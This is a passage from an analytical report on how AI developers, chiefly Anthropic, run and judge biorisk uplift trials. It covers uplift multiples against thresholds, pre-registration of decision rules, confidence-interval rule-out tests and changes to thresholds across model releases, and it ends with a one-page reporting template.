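| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 6 |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 7 |
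| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 4 |

The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. If AI also helped attackers discover new viruses, Righetti estimates that expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year. He values the 12,000 additional deaths in the main scenario at about $100 billion, which is the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. The close agreement between the medians is weaker evidence than it appears, because the reviewers were responding to his analysis and had seen how he structured the problem. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) also used forecasting, and considered how much safeguards would help.

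With a baseline like Righetti's, a reader can at least work out how many additional deaths Anthropic's limits might permit (own arithmetic). If today's risk is 2,000 expected deaths a year, 2.8× means 3,600 more and 5× means 8,000 more. Across his interval for today's risk, the increase at 2.8× ranges from about 260 to 63,000 deaths a year. His own scenario would exceed the 5× limit on his estimate, where expected deaths rise sevenfold, but fall between the two limits on the reviewers' medians, where they rise fourfold.

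## Fixing the decision rule in advance and applying it

A limit such as 2.8× restrains a developer only if the developer chose it, and decided how to apply it, before seeing the scores. Otherwise, people who want to release a model can choose the control group, measure or cutoff that lets it pass, perhaps without realising it. Pre-registration guards against this by requiring the organisers to make a dated record of their outcome measures, analysis and decision criteria before they see any data.

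### What to settle before the trial

Each row of the table changes one choice in the Opus 4 trial and leaves the participants' plans as they were (own arithmetic).

| Choice | How it could change the result |
|---|---|
| Control group | 2.52× against internet-only participants, but 1.5× against participants using Sonnet 4 |
| Rubric version | 2.09× if a 100-point rubric gains ten easy points that everyone earns |
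| Primary measure | 2.52× for mean scores, but no multiple at all for the share of plans without critical failures |
| Exclusions | 2.88× without one control participant who scored 50%, or 2.29× without one who scored 5% |
| Analysis | An upper confidence limit of 3.63× with the log-ratio method, or 3.88× with Fieller's |
| Threshold | Below the 2.8× limit, but above the 2× that Anthropic chose for a later trial |

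The exclusions row assumes a control group of nine. Dropping one person could push the result over the 2.8× limit, so organisers should say beforehand what disqualifies a participant, such as leaving early or secretly using AI.

The plan should also fix the number of participants. Organisers who check the multiple as they go, and stop recruiting when it looks low, will clear too many dangerous models. Anthropic called its Sonnet 4 results "initial" and planned more testing, but didn't expect the additional testing to change its decision. A plan written in advance would have stated which further results would change that decision.

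If the plan sets two thresholds, such as 2.8× and 5×, it also needs a default for results between them. A cautious default would be to apply the stricter safeguards until a larger trial gives a clearer result.

One team at Anthropic evaluated Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and wrote a report, which a second team reviewed and criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then decided which safeguards the model needed. The second team is a useful check, but everyone involved works for the company that wants to release the model.

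### How outsiders can tell that the rule came first

Dated public registration is the strongest evidence that a decision rule was fixed in advance. The organisers deposit their plan with a registry, where they can't edit it afterwards, and anyone can compare it with the published analysis. Private pre-specification is weaker, because the developer records its rule internally and outsiders have to trust its account of when it did so. A threshold that first appears beside its result is weaker still, because the developer might have chosen it after seeing the scores.

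A developer can register a plan without revealing sensitive details by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered a single word. A trusted reviewer who later receives the file can confirm that it matches the code.

| Trial | Criterion | Evidence that the criterion came first |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7, acquisition | Assisted group averages 80% | Anthropic's statement that it pre-registered this; the 2.8× and 5× limits came from later analysis |
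| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, acquisition | 2.8× and 5× | Printed beside the result, but also in the earlier Sonnet 3.7 card |
| Opus 4.5, virology | Above 2×, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures | Anthropic's statement that it pre-registered this |
| Opus 4.6, virology | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures | None; Anthropic changed the earlier criterion |
| Opus 4.6, creative biology | A significant difference, with some participants fully succeeding | Anthropic's statement that it pre-registered this |
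| Mythos Preview, virology | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures | Already public in the Opus 4.6 card |
| Mythos Preview, catastrophic scenarios | One plan that is both substantially uplifted and credible | None; printed beside the result |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 study | Accuracy of at least 8 out of 10 | None; OpenAI doesn't say that it chose its main outcome in advance |
| Laboratory trial with 153 novices | Completion of three core tasks | The researchers pre-registered it as the main outcome |

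When a developer reuses a published limit, readers can see that it was set before the new result. That counts in Anthropic's favour for Opus 4. But readers could not learn from the Sonnet 3.7 card which rubric, exclusions or statistical method the next trial would use, and Deloitte did change the rubric.

### Rule-out as a statistical test

Anthropic describes a rule-out evaluation as one that lets it "confidently determine" that a model lacks a capability. A measured multiple below the limit of 2.8 isn't enough for that, because if the true multiple were exactly 2.8, about half of all trials would produce a lower one by chance, however many people took part.

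A proper test checks whether the upper end of the confidence interval is below the 2.8× limit. If it is, the trial has ruled out a multiple that high at the chosen level of confidence. To rule a model in, the lower end would have to be above the 5× limit, which the ceiling on scores made impossible. Any other result is inconclusive.

The table applies this test to the intervals calculated earlier for each possible meaning of the ± in Anthropic's results. The first figure is the upper limit from the log-ratio method, and the figure in brackets is the upper limit from Fieller's method. Both are this report's own calculations.

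| If ± is | Opus 4 | Ruled out at 2.8×? | Sonnet 4 | Ruled out at 2.8×? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standard deviation | 3.63 (3.88) | No | 2.46 (2.61) | Yes |
| Half of a 95% interval | 4.41 (5.35) | No | 3.01 (3.61) | No |
| A standard error | 7.5 (no limit) | No | 5.3 (no limit) | No |

Opus 4 fails on all three readings. Sonnet 4 passes on only one, although it is one of the two plausible ones. Anthropic's statement that Sonnet 4 "does not meet" the bar for stricter safeguards therefore depends partly on a symbol the company didn't define.

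For Sonnet 4, the result can also depend on the confidence level. A 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but only the upper end matters for a rule-out, so an analyst could reasonably allow the full 5% there. On the middle reading, the upper limit for Sonnet 4 would then be 2.74 with the log-ratio method and 3.07 with Fieller's (own arithmetic). The model would pass with the first method and fail with the second. Both methods are defensible, so organisers need to choose one before they see the data.

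The Opus 4 result depends much less on these choices. Even with a 20% chance of error and the ± read as a standard deviation, the upper limit is 2.95, still above 2.8. On that reading, a model with a true multiple of 2.8 would score 2.52 or lower in about 28% of trials of this size (own arithmetic).

With nine people per group, the trial could rule out a true multiple of 2.8× only if the measured multiple were about 1.9× or lower. At the measured multiple of 2.52×, Anthropic would have needed about 110 people per group to rule out 2.8× (own arithmetic). These figures use the most favourable plausible reading of the ±.

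The test would often put stricter safeguards on useful models, and one objection is that it would do so for almost all of them because trials with hundreds of participants are unrealistic. A developer can, however, accept a higher chance of error or run a larger trial when a decision is close. If the rule only compared the measured multiple with the limit, a developer would have no reason to do either, because a tiny trial would be as likely as a large one to clear a borderline model.

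### The Opus 4 decision

Although 2.53× lay within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, the company released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards.

There is a good case for that judgement. The multiple was uncertain, and Anthropic also had evidence from Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who spent three days testing what the models would reveal. They noted substantially increased risk with Opus 4 in certain parts of the acquisition process, but only some improvement with Sonnet 4. The limit came from an uncertain model of the real world, so treating 2.79× as safe and 2.81× as dangerous would make little sense. A missed danger may also be far worse than a false alarm, as OpenAI argued about its own study.

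The objection to this decision is that nobody outside the company could have predicted it from the published limits. Anthropic had announced no margin around 2.8×. It judged 2.53× too close to the limit and 1.70× far enough below it, but outsiders can't tell what it would have done with a model that scored 2.1×. If staff can set a limit aside when a result falls just below it, they could also do so when a result falls just above it. They might then call a 2.9× model "close enough to acceptable", particularly if a rival had just released something similar.

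In this case the discretion led to more caution, so it did not reduce safety. A developer could keep that benefit by letting staff use their judgement to add safeguards to a model that passed, but not to clear one that failed.

A rule based on the upper confidence limit would have led to the same decision on Opus 4 without requiring discretion. It would have made Sonnet 4 the harder case, because Anthropic would have had to explain what its ± meant before clearing the model.

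### The virology trials since Opus 4.5

Anthropic kept the stricter safeguards for its later flagship models, so it turned its trials to the next threshold, CBRN-4. A model would cross this threshold by substantially helping a moderately resourced state weapons programme. In the trials, PhD-level participants wrote a protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus, and graders checked it for 18 possible critical failures. Deloitte designed the trial and rubric.

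| Model used | Mean score | Multiple | Mean critical failures | Days allowed | Threshold for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 1.32× | 9.57 | Not stated | – |
| Opus 4 | 49.8% | 1.82× | 8.36 | 2 | – |
| Opus 4.5 | 66.8%, later given as 61% | 1.97× | 5.8, later given as 5.6 | 4 | Above 2×, or fewer than 4.5 failures |
| Opus 4.6 | 52% | Not given | 6.6 | 3 | Fewer than 1.8 failures |
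| Mythos Preview | Not given as a number | Not given | 4.3 | 3 | Fewer than 1.8 failures |

Opus 4.5 scored 0.03 below the 2× threshold. Anthropic had described a result above 2× as "an important signal of increasing model capabilities", not as proof of danger, and had called both of its thresholds highly conservative. Anthropic concluded the model didn't cross CBRN-4, but admitted the rule-out was "less clear" than it would like. It also said it had a limited understanding of how state weapons programmes work, partly because it can't see restricted information.

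The trial was too small to distinguish 1.97× from 2×. Anthropic later reported that 10 people worked with the model and 11 without it. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, as they may have had in the Opus 4 acquisition trial, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5× to 2.5×, and a model whose true multiple was exactly 2 would score 1.97 or lower about 45% of the time. To rule out 2× after measuring 1.97×, Anthropic would have needed roughly 3,000 people per group (own arithmetic).

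An outside critic of the Opus 4.5 card thought the model was very probably below the threshold, but said they would have been much less sure from the card alone. Much of the critic's confidence came from assuming that Opus 4.5 wasn't a big jump from earlier models. The critic objected that Anthropic seemed to rely mainly on one text-based trial, whose result was extremely close to the threshold, and called for outside experts to review the biological tests.

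The two decisions are hard to reconcile on the multiples alone. Anthropic could not rule out the danger for Opus 4, which reached 90% of its limit (2.53 ÷ 2.8), but did rule it out for Opus 4.5, which reached 98% (1.97 ÷ 2). One reason to treat them differently is that Opus 4.5 also had a second criterion, critical failures, which it missed by more than one failure per protocol. Another is that Anthropic had tied the 2.8× limit to acceptable risk, but the 2× limit only to a signal worth noticing. However, safeguards designed to stop state-level attackers would also have been much more expensive to introduce, and a rule fixed in advance should resist that kind of pressure.

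Three months later, Anthropic gave the Opus 4.5 score as 61% instead of 66.8%, and its account of the trial does not explain the change. If the control group's score stayed the same, the multiple would fall from 1.97× to about 1.80× (own arithmetic). If the company regraded both groups, the multiple could have moved either way. A correction of this size matters because the original result was 0.03 from a threshold.

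### Moving the threshold from 4.5 failures to 1.8

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, citing further analysis and expert advice. It considered the new figure more representative of the obstacles people face when carrying out a complex protocol. It no longer mentioned the 2× criterion and published no uplift multiple for this trial.

Anthropic had warned in the Opus 4.5 card that it might revise its thresholds, and there is a good argument for this change. If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, an average of 4.5 per protocol would mean that about 0.6% of protocols had none, while an average of 1.8 would mean that about 15% had none (own arithmetic). The new threshold is therefore much closer to the point where sound protocols would start to appear. But it also lets a model improve a great deal before the trial triggers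 a warning.

The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose 6.6 failures missed both thresholds. But participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, which would have met the old threshold but was well short of the new one. Anthropic had published the new threshold before it released the Mythos Preview results, so it didn't change the threshold afterwards to clear the model. Still, Mythos Preview was the first model that would have triggered the original warning, and it came one release after Anthropic had withdrawn that warning.

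Anthropic described the Mythos Preview trial in more detail than earlier trials. Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. Everyone had 16 hours, although the number of days differed between trials. Mythos Preview users wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, but nobody wrote a complete one. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. Five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote on its own averaged 4.0 failures, slightly fewer than those written with human help.

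A threshold on the average can miss a change among the best participants. If two of twelve people wrote flawless protocols and the other ten had five failures each, the average would be 4.2 (50 ÷ 12), far above 1.8 (own arithmetic). Developers should therefore also set a criterion for the number of protocols with no critical failures.

### Trials judged by their best plans

Anthropic used such a criterion in two other trials. For Opus 4.6, it ran a creative biology trial in which 20 molecular biologists had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Anthropic says it pre-registered two conditions for concern: a significant difference between the groups, and full success by at least some participants. The assisted participants scored about twice as high as the control group, but the expert graders didn't broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed, so the second condition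 was not met.

Under the Opus 4.5 virology rule, by contrast, either a high multiple or a low number of failures would have been enough for concern. Requiring both conditions reduces false alarms but makes missed dangers more common. A plan should explain why it joins its conditions with "and" or "or", because the same doubling of scores can count as a warning under one rule and as reassurance under the other.

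In the Mythos Preview trial, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours to write a detailed scenario for a biological catastrophe. Anthropic would have considered the model's capability notable if at least one participant had produced a credible plan with substantial help from it and the results had differed from those of earlier models. The graders found no such plan.

Ten participants are too few to reliably find rare successes, even under a rule that one success can trigger. If one in 20 similar people could write such a plan with the model, a trial of ten would produce no successes about 60% of the time (own arithmetic). Anthropic also does not describe a control group for this trial, so if a participant had succeeded, graders would have had to judge how much the model had contributed.

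### The move to overall judgement in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Earlier versions required it to decide which level of safeguards each model needed, so the system cards emphasised whether a test could rule a capability in or out. Anthropic said it would now place less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on its overall assessment of risk. It must still say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it may explain that decision in less detail if the relevant safeguards are already in place.

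This approach makes some sense. Later models passed most of the automated tests, so those tests could no longer measure how far above the limit the models were. No single trial covers a whole attack, and a developer with good evidence from several sources shouldn't ignore it because one multiple was 1.97. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an overall judgement the way they can check a multiple against a limit. Anthropic acknowledged that its assessments increasingly rely on subjective judgements rather than easily interpreted results.

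Anthropic also changed the wording of the threshold when it assessed Mythos Preview, replacing CBRN-4 with CB-2, which covered significant help with novel weapons capable of far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" by making people more productive. It said it meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the text.

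By the time of Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had revised its CB-2 threshold. A model now crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team no longer needs to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. The revision may well describe the feared capability better, but it also means that a model that arguably met the old wording doesn't meet the new one.

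Anthropic listed no virology protocol trial for Mythos 5 and published no uplift multiple for biology. Instead, five teams wrote catastrophic scenarios. Each team had a PhD biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift for most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic got its strongest evidence of danger from a different exercise, in which six teams used Mythos 5 on a defensive problem in plant biology. Three teams included plant disease specialists, and three had only general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but the teams finished in 16 hours.

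The ranking is weak evidence, because generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five if specialists and generalists were equally good (own arithmetic). The time saving is striking, but it comes from comparing a real result with the graders' guess about people who didn't take part. An internet-only group would have made both results easier to interpret.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 didn't cross CB-2, citing the model's poor strategic judgement and weakness at producing new ideas, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also restricted biological research with Fable 5, the general-use version, and offered vetted users fuller access. As with Opus 4, the company added safeguards without having shown that the model crossed the threshold.

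Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 5, with no uplift trial, because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos 5 in this field. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on those tests and slightly better on some, but Anthropic said it had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger. Skipping a trial is reasonable if the new model really is weaker. However, relying on this comparison means that any doubt about Mythos 5 also applies to Opus 5, and automated tests can't show whether people get more help from the new model.

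In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi had foreseen this kind of trouble. He agreed with releasing Opus 4.6 but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and wasn't on track to give reliable answers by Opus 5.

**Mythos 5.1** followed on 1 September 2026. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence that month agreed that the model probably didn't cross CB-2, but found that the decision depended too heavily on a few experts. Some evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three experts assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the model's human competitors had two to ten times the resources. They also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside organisations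 access to a similar version of the model to study other dangers.

Such an assessment could serve much of the purpose of a fixed numerical rule if the reviewers saw the private data and published their own conclusion. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, has not asked for one. By 2 October, the Anthropic (2026) model reports page already featured Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper companion to another new model, Opus 5.5. Releases a few weeks apart leave little time for trials, so developers need to decide in advance which models are different enough to require a new one.

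### Other developers' criteria

In July 2025, OpenAI took a precaution similar to Anthropic's by treating ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as having "High" biological capability and adding the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI defines that level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Both companies acted because they couldn't show that a model was safe enough. But OpenAI did not publish a multiple that could be compared with a limit, so outsiders could not tell how close the decision was.

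In their 2025 safety frameworks, Google DeepMind and Meta described their thresholds in words and gave no numerical limit for uplift. Verbal thresholds are harder to game by adjusting a rubric, but two people can read the same results and disagree about whether the uplift is "significant".

The framework by Gupta and colleagues does include a numerical threshold, the 10% increase described earlier, which must also be statistically significant. This standard is sensible for confirming uplift but poor for ruling it out, because smaller and noisier trials produce fewer significant differences. A developer that treated every unconfirmed result as clearance could make a dangerous model easier to release by recruiting fewer people.

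### A one-page reporting template

A developer could fill in the middle column and register it before recruiting anyone, then publish both columns with the result. It could complete every entry without having to reveal the task, the rubric's criteria or the contents of a plan.

| Item | Record before the trial | Publish with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Threat model in general terms, and the decision the trial will inform | The decision, and whether it followed the rule |
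| AI model | Version, tools and which safeguards are off | Differences from the released version |
| Participants | Training, experience with AI, pay and time limit | Numbers recruited and finishing in each group |
| Control group | Permitted tools, including AI search summaries | Trial dates and any secret AI use |
| Assignment | Method of random assignment | Departures from it |
| Sample size | People per group and when recruitment stops | Final group sizes |
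| Grading | Rubric version, number of graders and blinding | Agreement between graders; old and new scores if the rubric changed |
| Primary measure | One measure, such as the ratio of mean scores | Both means, standard deviations, the ratio and the difference |
| Critical failures | What counts as one | Mean per plan, and number of plans with none |
| Exclusions | Reasons for removing a participant | Number removed, and the result with them included |
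| Analysis | Interval method, confidence level and any correction for multiple tests | The interval, and a clear label for every ± |
| Rule-out | Limit that the upper end of the interval must stay below | Ruled out or not |
| Rule-in | Limit that the lower end must exceed, and whether the control score allows it | Ruled in or not |
| Results in between | Default safeguards and any follow-up trial | Action taken |
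| Other evidence | Tests that could add safeguards, and any that could remove them | Their results and effect on the decision |
| Decision-makers | Names or roles, and an outside reviewer | The reviewer's own conclusion |
| Changes | Date and location of the registered plan | Every change, with its date and whether anyone had seen the data |
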